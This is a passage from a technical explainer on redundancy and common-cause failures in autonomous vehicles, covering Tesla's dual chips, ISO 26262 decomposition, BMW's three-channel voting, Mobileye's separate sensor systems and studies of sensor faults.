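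If a flipped bit makes the two chips' plans differ, the car can calculate them again, and the error will probably be gone. Recalculating does not help if one chip is permanently damaged, because the plans will keep differing. The car then has to identify the broken chip and continue with the other, which requires self-tests as well as a comparison of the plans.

The second chip apparently did not work as a backup at first. WikiChip dates volume shipments to March 2019, but Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3’s Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* reported, based on an owner's inspection of the code, that the redundancy appeared to go live only months later, with software version 2019.40.50.1.

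Sources disagree on whether the second chip in Tesla's current computer, AI4, is still a full backup. Electrek's *Tesla AI4 vs. NVIDIA Thor* argues that Tesla has used up AI4's capacity and now needs both chips to run its software, which makes redundancy for driverless operation harder to achieve. According to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, Tesla maintains that both chips run the same tasks, continuously check each other's results and can each take over immediately.

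Musk's remarks seem to conflict with the claim that both chips run the same tasks. *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, UA.News' summary of an Electrek report, reports that version 15 of Full Self-Driving draws a live picture of the surroundings for the car's occupants, using half of one of the second chip's three accelerators. The chips therefore do not carry identical loads. This alone does not prove that the backup is gone, since the car could drop the display feature as soon as the other chip failed. Waymo's newest computer also divides its work.

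Tesla has not said whether one chip can still bring the car to a safe stop, according to UA.News. The 2019 computer was clearly designed with a full backup, but for the current one, outsiders can establish only that the second chip is used for other work. This matters less in a car with an attentive driver, but nobody can take over in a Cybercab.

### The beta factor

Even two complete and separate computers can fail together. Engineers express how often with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a part's failures that hit its twin too. Engineers in the nuclear industry began using it in the 1970s. If a part fails at a rate of λ (lambda) per hour, the model splits that rate in two. A share β comes from causes that disable both parts, and the rest comes from causes that disable only one. For a period of one hour this gives:

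probability that both fail ≈ βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

If each of two redundant parts has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour and beta is 2%, shared causes contribute 2% of 1 in 100,000, or 2 in 10 million, to the probability of losing both in the same hour. Independent failures add only about 1 in 10 billion, so the total is still about 2 in 10 million, roughly 2,000 times higher than if the two parts were independent. The formula has nearly the same form as ρ*p* + *p*², with beta in place of the error correlation.

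The second part is still worth having because it makes a total loss 50 times rarer, but that figure depends almost entirely on beta. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which the car industry derived ISO 26262, has a scoring scheme that sets beta between 0.5% and 5% for electronic logic and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. Measures such as physical separation and different designs raise the score and lower beta. For the part in the example, a beta of 0.5% would give 1 double failure in 20 million hours, and a beta of 10% would give 1 in a million.

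The strictest grade in ISO 26262 allows about one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Even with the better figure, the pair in the example would fail 20 times as often as that if losing both parts always caused a crash. To meet the limit, the designer would need either a beta of 0.1% or parts that fail 20 times less often.

A robotaxi also runs only briefly on one part after its duplicate fails. If it takes two minutes to stop, the chance that the remaining part fails in that time for an unrelated reason is about 1 in 3 million. Almost all the risk of a double failure therefore comes from events that disable both parts at once.

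### What two computers can share

Power is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Two computers on one supply both shut down if it fails, and two supplies can still fail together if a short circuit in one pulls down the voltage of the other. The remedy is two supplies with a switch between them that opens fast enough to isolate the fault.

A clock signal that stops or runs too fast can disrupt every core that depends on it, so both cores in a lockstep pair may make the same error at the same time. A watchdog with its own oscillator will detect the clock fault because it measures time independently.

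A failed pump or a coolant leak can overheat both computers. Waymo connects its computer to the vehicle's own liquid cooling, and ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the liquid can reach 60°C in cars parked in the Phoenix sun. If one loop cools both halves of the computer, losing it would put both at risk of overheating, although Waymo has not described the loop's layout in that detail. Overheating usually develops over seconds or minutes, so temperature sensors can give the car time to stop before either half shuts down.

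Water can get through a failed seal and short out everything in a housing, and a minor collision can crush two cables that run side by side. Engineers therefore put duplicate parts in separate housings in different parts of the car and run their cables along separate routes. Each of Waymo's duplicate CAN buses has its own connector, so the backup covers a broken connector as well as a broken bus.

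Julitz and colleagues found that designs with everything in one control unit are more reliable when parts fail independently, because they have fewer parts. Designs with several units are more reliable when failures share a cause, and they can use units of different kinds. Only using different kinds of units helps against a flaw in the chip's design. Saxena therefore recommends physical redundancy with different designs, along with rigorous testing.

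### A broken chip and a misread scene

These measures bring beta down to a few per cent or less for broken parts, but not for mistakes by the neural network that the computers run.

Suppose two chips run the same network on the same camera image of the pedestrian in the dark coat. The network can detect this person, but one chip has a damaged circuit, so the healthy chip reports a pedestrian and the damaged one reports an empty road. The comparator detects the difference, and the car can brake, recalculate or hand control to a backup.

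Now suppose both chips work correctly, but the network treats the person as background. Both chips do the same arithmetic on the same numbers and get the same result, an empty road. The comparator detects no difference, so the car does not brake. Adding Stoffel's third computer would not help, because it would produce the same hash. In the formula, the share of one chip's misses that the other repeats is 100% and the error correlation is 1, so the second chip adds no protection against these misses.

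More reliable chips do not prevent a neural network's mistakes, because two chips that run the same network correctly on the same input will make the same mistake. A backup can catch the network's misreading only if it works in a different way, as Waymo's separate collision avoidance systems may do. Waymo has not published how often those systems detect a person whom the main system has missed.

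## ISO 26262: what the car industry's standard asks of redundant channels

A carmaker that adds a second channel usually wants permission to develop each channel less strictly than it would have to develop a single one. ISO 26262 sets the conditions for this. Channels that fail because parts break or programs contain bugs can meet them, but BMW's engineers concluded that perception channels, which sometimes interpret the scene incorrectly, cannot.

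### How engineers grade a hazard

Engineers take something the car might do wrong in a particular situation and rate it in three ways. *Severity* runs from S0 to S3, where S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries. *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the behaviour would be dangerous. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, describes how easily the driver or other people could prevent the harm, where C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could.

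A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Adding the digits of the ratings gives the same result: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management (QM). A steering motor that suddenly turns the wheels at motorway speed is rated S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10, or ASIL D.

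Werling and colleagues grade a harder case for their traffic-jam system. The car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, suddenly leaving the obstacle in front of the automated car. In their example this happens once in 50 hours of driving, so exposure is E2. Nobody is ready to take over, so controllability is C3, and a crash could kill, so severity is S3. The three ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

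The grade depends partly on how much people use the car. A car driven 400 hours a year encounters this obstacle about eight times a year. A car that drove in such traffic for 15 hours a day would encounter it about twice a week, enough for E3 and therefore ASIL C. Werling and colleagues see this as a flaw, because they want an automated car to be safer per hour than a human driver, however many hours it drives.

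An ASIL determines how much checking the developers must do. For ASIL B software, this includes automated analysis of the code and tests that run every line and every branch. The ASIL does not specify how often the software may fail, so Werling and colleagues calculate that separately. If the car never reacted to the obstacle, and one crash in ten was fatal, there would be a fatal crash every 500 hours. To reduce that to one in a billion hours, the car may fail to react in only 1 encounter in 2 million. Werling and colleagues chose these numbers for clarity rather than realism. Still, ASIL B is the second-lowest of the four grades, and the grade alone does not indicate that the target is so demanding.

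### Splitting one requirement between two channels

*Decomposition* replaces one strict requirement with two redundant ones that have lower grades. For example, the steering motor must never turn the wheels without a command. Engineers could develop a single controller to ASIL D, or they could develop the controller to ASIL B and add a separate circuit, also ASIL B, that cuts power to the motor when its force exceeds a limit.

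ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement into B(D) + B(D), C(D) + A(D) or D(D) + QM(D). If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two new grades always add up to the original one.

The letter in brackets records the original grade because some requirements do not change. Engineers still have to integrate and test the two parts together to ASIL D, and the limit on random hardware failures stays the same. Decomposition therefore relaxes only the measures against systematic faults, on the assumption that the two channels will not contain the same mistake.

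ISO 26262 does not specify how much the second channel must reduce failures. In its parent standard, IEC 61508, neighbouring grades differ by a factor of ten. If the same steps applied here, lowering each channel from ASIL D to ASIL B would let it fail 100 times as often, and the second channel would have to reduce failures by a factor of 100 to compensate. The diverse programs that Bloomfield and colleagues assessed reduced failures by a factor of 10 to 100 on average, so only the best of them would have been enough.

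The standard attaches two conditions to decomposition. The first is that the channels must be sufficiently independent, which engineers establish through a *dependent failure analysis*. They look for two kinds of problem:

- A *cascading failure* starts in one channel and spreads to the other. For example, a bug in the steering controller might overwrite memory that the cut-off circuit relies on.
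- A common-cause failure reaches both channels from outside, as when they lose a shared clock signal.

*Freedom from interference* means only that there are no cascading failures, as Embitel's *How Important Is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* points out. Independence also requires that there be no common-cause failures. Two programs can be shielded from each other and still contain the same bug if both teams worked from the same faulty specification. Dependent failure analysis therefore covers shared suppliers, software libraries and development tools as well as shared wiring. If it finds too little independence, both channels keep the original grade, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), and the manufacturer has to develop two ASIL D channels instead of two ASIL B ones.

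The second condition is that each channel must meet the original requirement by itself. The steering example meets this condition because a correct controller prevents the unwanted movement without the cut-off circuit, and the circuit prevents it whatever the controller does.

### BMW's three channels

Testing the 1 in 2 million target directly would take about 2 million encounters with a partly blocked lane, all without a failure. Such encounters are too rare on the road, and staging that many on a test track would take too long. Werling and colleagues therefore use three channels, one each for radar, camera and lidar.

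Each channel tracks objects with its own neural network and requests emergency braking if an obstacle in the lane is closer than the car's stopping distance. The car brakes when at least two of the three channels request it, so one faulty channel cannot prevent a necessary stop or cause an unnecessary one.

If the channels miss obstacles independently, each needs to pass only about 2,450 encounters without a miss to support the target. But if the error correlation between each pair is 0.01, three channels of that quality fail 8 to 25 times as often as the target allows.

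The channels can also detect an obstacle too late, so Werling and colleagues work with distances as well as misses. The car begins to react at the middle of the three distances at which the channels request braking. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react needs 28 metres to stop. If radar detects the obstacle only at 15 metres but camera and lidar detect it early enough to request braking at 28 metres, the middle value is still 28 metres and the car stops in time. If lidar also detects it late, at 12 metres, the middle value is 15 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h.

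A *comfort channel* does the normal driving, and this braking system's three-way vote overrides it only if that channel has not reacted strongly enough. The comfort channel can therefore fail without causing a crash, as long as the vote works.

Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with this design, and it was not good enough. The simulated car caused about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours in this one situation, while the human drivers in their example caused 0.15 per million hours in all situations. Speed was the main reason. At higher speeds all three channels detected the obstacle at a shorter distance, and the car needed more room to stop. Instead of adding a fourth channel, the engineers limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane, because the stopped vehicles usually came from a jam there.

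Personal Pilot L3, which BMW sells for driving in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, uses a slightly more complicated version of this architecture. Its comfort channel combines data from all the sensors and takes safety limits into account. Each sensor channel also calculates its own limit. If the car violates two or more of these limits, it switches to a safe fallback path, much as in the doer/checker/fallback design. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected on the road, but they give no figures.

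### Why BMW did not lower the grades

A software bug in one of the three channels cannot make the car brake or stop it from braking, because the other two outvote it. Werling and colleagues therefore see a case for developing each channel below ASIL B. They kept all three at ASIL B because the second condition requires each channel to meet the original requirement by itself. That requirement is to avoid the collision, and no single channel can guarantee it, since every perception system sometimes misses an obstacle.

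The condition guards against a real danger, although they regard it as a limitation of the standard. In their three-sensor pedestrian example, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000 for the camera, lidar and radar. If all three sensors work and are independent, the vote fails about once in 100,000 encounters. If a bug silently disables the lidar channel, the car brakes only when both the camera and the radar detect the pedestrian. Because each of them sometimes misses, the car then fails in about 4 of every 1,000 encounters, more than 300 times as often.

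Werling and colleagues suggest that a numerical analysis of how bugs and perception errors interact could justify lower grades. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind the analysis, perhaps in a new edition of the standard. In July 2024, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, marked the part on decomposition for revision.

### What different sensors still have in common

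Engineers can often remove the shared causes of hardware and software faults, for example by giving each channel its own power supply or protected memory. Werling and colleagues argue that engineers can reduce shared influences on perception but not eliminate them. Radar, camera and lidar work on different physical principles, but they all observe the same scene. Radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object, such as the vehicle blocking the lane, from the background.

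Some influences also affect more than perception. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car tends to detect obstacles late when it needs more room to stop. A slippery road can also make a backup plan fail. For example, if the steering control fails on ice and the car tries to brake to a safe stop, it may slide.

Under the safety method, engineers train the three networks on separately collected data and check the shared training tools for errors. They then measure how the channels perform in each type of situation, so that the risk estimate for a blocked lane reflects how hard stationary vehicles are to detect. They also track influences that have only a weak effect on each channel but affect several at once. With these steps, the risk estimate accounts for the known dependence between channels, but the channels are still not independent.

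The unknown part is harder to measure because channels rarely fail in tests and almost never fail together. If two channels each miss 2 obstacles in 1,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they miss the same obstacle about 50 times as often as independent channels would. A test of 1,000 encounters would still have about an 80% chance of showing no joint miss.

### Where ISO 26262 stops

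ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers specified. Werling and colleagues point out that hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction if nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes. Similarly, a network that runs exactly as trained but misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in this sense. The standard also excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its part on decomposition.

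ISO 21448 covers such functional insufficiencies. Engineers look for situations that trigger them, improve the function, test it again, and continue to monitor it after the car goes on sale. In driver assistance, the roles of the two standards are easy to separate. ISO 26262 applies to the limit on a lane-keeping aid's steering force, which is an ASIL D safeguard. ISO 21448 applies to the occasional drift that the driver corrects. Engineers can set a target for this, such as one drift in 1,000 hours, and verify it in road tests.

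At Level 3 and above the division no longer works, because the same perception software must be free of dangerous bugs and also almost never miss anything. ISO 21448 recommends splitting an acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how.

The 2019 paper on decomposition, which the engineering society SAE first announced as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*, proposes extending dependent failure analysis to these performance weaknesses. The analysis would then cover whether a camera and a lidar fail in the same fog, as well as whether they share a power supply.

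ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts both standards to AI and focuses mostly on training data and development tools. It takes the AI component's performance targets as given and does not explain how to derive them. According to Werling and colleagues, it recommends the same methods at every ASIL. Lowering a network from ASIL D to B(D) would therefore save work on the ordinary code and hardware around it, but ISO/PAS 8800 would still recommend the same methods for training it.

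Werling and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that the existing standards alone were not enough to show that a car at Level 3 or above is safe. They do not discuss ISO/TS 5083:2025, which gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a complete automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It covers the whole vehicle and complements ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on the vehicle's AI components.

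### What the UN rules ask

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries write one version, the Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. Under the other, UN Regulation No. 185, a car approved in one participating country can be accepted in others.

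Regulation No. 185 is not yet final. The United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation does not bind American robotaxis until the United States adopts it domestically. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country may adopt all or part of it.

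Neither version appears to prescribe backup channels. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, finds that the draft mandates no particular technology and sets no numerical requirements. NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions includes driving performance, a safety management system, testing and monitoring, but has no separate item on redundancy.

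Manufacturers must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the forum's working group on automated driving systems, explained that the rules rely more on safety cases and on monitoring cars in service than on pass/fail tests. A manufacturer that counts on two channels would have to justify their independence in its safety case, but the rules set no upper limit on ρ.

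The rules require redundancy indirectly. In some situations a car must reach a *mitigated risk condition*, normally a full stop with the parking brake on. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which the rules determine when a car must do this, but the manufacturer chooses how. A car whose only computer has failed cannot steer itself to a stop, so in practice a robotaxi needs a second computer.

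Another proposal, an August 2026 draft, concerns the failures that manufacturers must report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would change the wording on loss of redundancy and replace "failure in an actuator" with a hardware failure that compromises the system's ability to do all the driving. A car with two steering motors can still steer if one burns out, so the manufacturer might not have to report the loss of the backup, depending on the final wording about redundancy.

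### A transformer with separate branches

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich have tried to apply the standard's idea of redundancy inside a single neural network. They start from a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its *attention* layers calculate how strongly each piece of the input should influence the others.

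In the proposal, each type of sensor has its own *encoder*, a branch that converts raw data into lists of numbers representing the scene. Attention layers combine the numbers from all branches, and *decoders* turn the result into outputs such as object positions or driving commands. If one sensor fails, the other branches continue to supply information. Kirchner and colleagues argue that the independence of the branches "structurally parallels" ISO 26262's requirement that redundant subsystems be free of common-cause failures, and they compare the attention layers to a voter.

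A transformer that combines camera and lidar data does not keep their errors separate as a voter does. In BMW's design, a faulty channel can change only its own vote. In a transformer, wrong numbers from the camera branch enter the same calculation as the lidar's and can change how much weight the lidar receives. A dependent failure analysis is meant to exclude this kind of interference between branches.

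The branches also end before the network produces a result, so none of them is a complete channel. They all feed the same attention layers and decoders. If a decoder has learned to treat a certain outline as a shadow, it will do so whichever sensor supplied the outline. A corrupted decoder weight would also affect the processing of data from every branch.

Kirchner and colleagues do not specify what data each branch would train on. If all the branches learned from the same drives, a type of pedestrian missing from the camera data would be missing from the lidar data too. Training the whole network together also links the branches, because each is adjusted to improve the combined output. A network that usually succeeds with the camera alone may learn to give the lidar little weight, even in the rare scenes where only the lidar shows the pedestrian.

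The planned implementation has less separation than the general design. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills the gaps between the points and feeds the combined picture to a single image encoder. The only other encoder handles the driver's text requests. A misalignment between lidar and camera would put the lidar's measurements in the wrong place before the network processed anything.

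The design also does not meet the condition that each channel fulfil the original requirement on its own. Kirchner and colleagues expect acceptable performance after a sensor is lost only if the remaining sensors provide enough information for the task. Without the camera, for example, lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

The proposal could still help with a failed sensor, especially if training includes examples with one input missing. Kirchner and colleagues ran no experiments. They did not verify that the branches are independent or monitor how the network combines them, and they leave both to future work. A useful experiment would be to run the network on the same difficult scenes with only the camera and then with only the lidar, and to count how often both versions miss the same person.

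Even a low count would not make the combined network equivalent to separate channels. Suppose the camera cannot distinguish the person in the dark coat from the road, but lidar and radar both detect an outline. BMW's channels would vote two to one to brake. In the transformer, the outline is one input among many, and the car brakes only if the shared layers have learned to give it more weight than a camera image that appears to show an empty road.

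## Mobileye's separate camera and radar-lidar systems

Mobileye separates its sensors more completely than the transformer with separate branches or BMW's braking channels do. The Israeli company, which supplies carmakers with driver-assistance chips and software, has built two systems that can each drive a car. One uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. The design relies on *sensor diversity*, meaning that the two systems' sensors work on different physical principles.

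### One picture of the road or two

Most driverless cars merge the data from all their sensors into one *world model*, a digital picture of the road and everything on it. This is called *sensor fusion*. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that fused sensors complement each other but are not redundant, because the car needs all of them to build its only world model. Mobileye's alternative, which it calls True Redundancy, processes camera data in one channel and radar and lidar data in another. Each channel has to build a complete world model.

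If only the lidar detects a person in a dark coat, a network that fuses camera and lidar data may discount the detection before any other part of the car can compare the two sensors. If the car instead builds one world model from the cameras and another from radar and lidar, only the second contains a pedestrian, and the car can act on that disagreement.

Mobileye ran two fleets of development cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar, to make sure each system could work without the other. In a production car, the camera system is primary and the radar-lidar system is the backup. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, and asked, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?"

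Each system also has some internal diversity. Mobileye's camera system detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in a single image and by triangulating from several cameras.

Shashua argued for keeping the two systems separate in 2018, a week after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* gives his view that fusing sensors is good for comfort but bad for safety. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, separation also lets a car keep driving if one system fails, whereas a car with fused sensors has to stop immediately.

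Separating the systems can also make a person harder to detect. Suppose the cameras pick up only a faint shape of a pedestrian and the lidar gets only a few reflections from the same spot. Each system alone may filter out its weak signal as noise, while a fused network could combine the two signals and detect the pedestrian.

Mobileye replies that a fused network may never learn to use its sensors so well. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give an artificial example with three sensors, each wrong once in 1,000 cases and independent of the others. The camera signal is hard to interpret, while the radar and lidar signals are easy. A network trained on all three soon gets nearly everything right from radar and lidar alone. The camera then makes a difference only in the roughly 2 cases in 1,000 where radar and lidar disagree, so the network has very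 few examples from which to learn the camera's pattern. Learning it takes about 1,000 times as long as it would with the camera alone, and until then the network is no better than a single sensor. Training a separate network for each sensor and taking a majority vote avoids the problem.

The example shows that fusion can waste a sensor, but not that this happens on the road. The signals are made up, and a developer could train each sensor's branch separately before joining them.

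### Why two systems might need less testing

Mobileye's strongest argument is about testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the company's founding paper on the subject, sets a target of at most one accident in a billion hours caused by the car's own mistakes. Checking that directly takes more than a billion hours of driving, and 3.3 million American cars are driven for a billion hours in a year.

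The paper proposes three systems instead, built separately on different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority wins. It considers two kinds of mistake: a *miss*, when a system treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a *ghost*, when it treats a safe one as dangerous. Suppose each system makes each kind of mistake with probability at most *p*. The vote goes wrong only if two systems make the same kind of mistake together, and three systems form three pairs. This gives:

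probability of a wrong vote ≤ 6*cp*²

The factor *c* is 1 if the systems are independent and 10 if two of them fail together ten times as often as independent systems would. The 6 comes from three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake. If *c* is 1, the vote meets the target of one error in a billion even if each system is wrong once in 100,000 examples. Developers can therefore test each system on roughly 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

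Mobileye later simplified this for two systems. According to its *True Redundancy* page, a fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of test data for every software update, while separate systems need only tens of thousands of hours each. If their failures are independent, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together once in 100 million hours.

By the formula ρ*p* + *p*², a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures a hundred times more frequent and removes most of the reduction in test data. The three-system design is affected more because its individual error rates are lower. At one mistake in 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 makes *c* about 1,000, and the upper bound on the rate of wrong votes rises to about 600 in a billion. Bringing it back to one in a billion would require each system to make no more than one mistake in about 60 million examples. Developers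 would then reduce test data by a factor of about 17 instead of 10,000.

The paper states that its conclusion depends on *c*, but its argument that *c* is small is based on how sensors work, and it reports no measurement of *c*.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

A majority vote works for deciding whether to brake but not for deciding where the lane runs, because three systems can produce three different curves. Averaging the curves can be worse than choosing any one of them. If one curve follows a motorway exit and another stays on the main road, their average leads into the barrier between the two.

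Placing a detected vehicle in the wrong lane can be as dangerous as missing it. The 2017 paper gives the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a vehicle stopped 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking firmly at once if the vehicle is in its lane, but need not slow down much if the vehicle is at the side of the road. An error of five metres, about 3% of the distance, may be enough to confuse the two positions.

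Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a rule for such decisions called *Primary–Guardian–Fallback*, which is Mobileye's version of doer/checker/fallback. The Primary predicts where the lane is. The Guardian checks whether that lane is valid, without predicting one itself. The car follows the Primary's lane if it is valid, and otherwise follows the lane that the Fallback has predicted separately.

Suppose each of the three is wrong with probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon), and their errors are independent. The combination goes wrong in only three ways:

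- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian approves its lane. The probability is ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its lane, and the Fallback is wrong too. The probability is ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, the Guardian wrongly rejects its lane, and the Fallback is wrong. The probability is again ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³. For small ε this is about 3ε², which engineers call an error "of order ε²". Making each part ten times less likely to err therefore makes the whole about a hundred times less likely to err. The system fails only if at least two of its three parts are wrong, as in a majority vote. For a yes-or-no question, the two rules are the same. Mobileye gives the example of a camera as Primary, radar as Guardian and lidar as Fallback. If the camera and radar agree about braking, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one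 of them, so following the lidar means following the majority.

Correlated errors weaken this rule, just as they weaken a vote. The table assumes that each part is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and every pair has the same error correlation. Where a value falls in its range depends on how often all three parts are wrong together.

| Error correlation ρ | Wrong results per million decisions | Improvement over one system |
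|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | about 330 times |
| 0.01 | 11 to 33 | 30 to 90 times |
| 0.1 | 100 to 300 | 3 to 10 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | none |

Mistakes shared by the Primary and the Guardian are the most worrying, because the car steers by them without using the Fallback. If both were trained on drives with similar road markings, the Guardian may accept the same wrong lane that the Primary detected.

### The case for cameras alone

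Tesla rejects the idea that more kinds of sensor make a car safer. In a post on X in August 2025, Elon Musk argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because, when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear "which one wins". He said Tesla had turned off the radar in its cars to make them safer, and that such disagreements were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways.

Besides cost, the argument is that road signs, lane markings and brake lights are meant for eyes, so a car needs excellent camera perception whatever other sensors it carries. Mobileye agrees, and the 2017 paper lists high resolution, texture and low price as the advantages of cameras. Other sensors also add false objects. Radar can react to irrelevant metal, and Possenti and colleagues describe how radio waves that bounce off several surfaces create ghost targets.

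Such phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision in simulations by Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), as did missed objects. For *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, they ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. In 9,661 of these, they corrupted the information that the perception software passed to the planner.

The effect of a disagreement depends on the number of systems and the rule for combining them. Suppose each system misses 1,000 of every million real obstacles, reports a nonexistent obstacle in 1,000 of every million situations where the road is clear, and errs independently of the others.

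| Design | Misses per million | Ghosts per million |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two systems, brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Two systems, brake only if both do | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Three systems, brake if two do | 3 | 3 |

Musk's objection is reasonable when a car has only two systems. If the car brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, it almost never misses one, but phantom braking doubles. If both must agree, phantom braking almost disappears but misses double. Mobileye's claim that the two systems' chances of a miss can be multiplied together holds only under the first rule. With three systems, a majority vote reduces both mistakes, if the systems err independently. Werling and colleagues note that BMW's three-way vote has both benefits.

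Removing the second sensor does not determine which sensor was right, either. If a camera-only car misses the pedestrian, it has no other type of sensor that might detect them, and it drives on. A car with eight cameras also has to resolve conflicts between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, three months after Musk's post, with cameras, lidar and radar on every car.

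Mobileye objects to Tesla's training method as well as its sensors. It argues that a network trained to imitate drivers copies common behaviour, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign, even when the correct behaviour is rarer. Mobileye also cites data that owners collected on Tesla's Full Self-Driving to argue that more training data alone brought only gradual improvement. The owners' data covered version 12.5, from 2024, so it is poor evidence about the software of late 2026.

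The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) pointed out that putting cameras first and other sensors second serves Mobileye's commercial interest, since the company sells camera technology. It also noted that General Motors' technology chief regarded lidar as a primary sensor.

By 2026 the industry had still not agreed on whether driverless cars need lidar. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists Tesla with 8 to 11 cameras and no lidar, and Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, with cameras, lidar and radar. Mercedes uses all three in its Level 3 system, while Volvo has a later configuration of its EX90 without lidar. The Cybercab now carries the public, so a car can evidently drive without lidar. The dispute is therefore about rare events. Settling it would require comparing how often a camera-only car misses something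 that radar or lidar would have detected with how often those sensors would have made it brake unnecessarily.

### What different sensors still share

Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. The 2017 paper argues that the camera misses objects in such weather, while the lidar detects ghosts (objects that aren't there) because particles in the air reflect its light. Since these are different mistakes, the two sensors would still be nearly independent for each kind. The paper adds that lidar ghosts would make the car drive slowly in fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop would not be dangerous.

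This argument is only partly convincing. Possenti and colleagues report that fog, rain and snow also weaken the lidar's signal, so it has a shorter range and returns fewer points. The lidar can then miss a distant pedestrian at the same time as the camera. Radar is less affected by fog, but water or dirt on its cover can weaken its signal too.

Possenti and colleagues published a classification of sensor faults in November 2026. It divides them by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and *synergistic* faults. Synergistic faults combine several causes. They also released software with 94 routines that simulate sensor faults in recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each at four levels of severity. They found that earlier research mostly examined one sensor at a time and rarely considered faults in combination. They give examples of corrupted data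 but do not measure how often two sensors fail together.

The best available measurements of the effects of light and vibration come from a fused system. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Apollo processes camera and lidar data with separate networks and then merges the results. For each type of fault, they created 100 simulated scenarios and drove each one with and without the fault. They counted a violation if the car crashed, blocked others, broke a speed limit, ran a red light or failed to arrive only when the fault was present. A search program varied the details of each fault to find versions that caused trouble.

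Apollo tolerated many camera faults. Out of 100 scenarios, a slightly turned camera led to violations in an average of 0.6, and mist on the lens in 0.2. Faults that destroyed the structure of the image were worse, with violations in 34.2 scenarios for a broken lens and 28.1 for overexposure. Lidar faults were worse still. A turned lidar caused violations in 95 scenarios and a displaced one in 90.6, and even the mildest lidar fault caused them in 51.

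Mobileye's criticism of fusion is consistent with these results. When Apollo's lidar was out of position, its camera was working perfectly, but the merged picture was wrong. A separate camera system would have kept a picture unaffected by the lidar fault, although the car would still have needed a way to decide which picture to follow. The search was designed to find the most harmful versions of each fault, so the numbers are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

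Strong light, such as an oncoming high beam, is a shared cause in the strict sense because it overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar at once. Tian and colleagues found that lidar interference alone caused violations in 65.7 scenarios, and that interfering with both sensors together made violations significantly more frequent.

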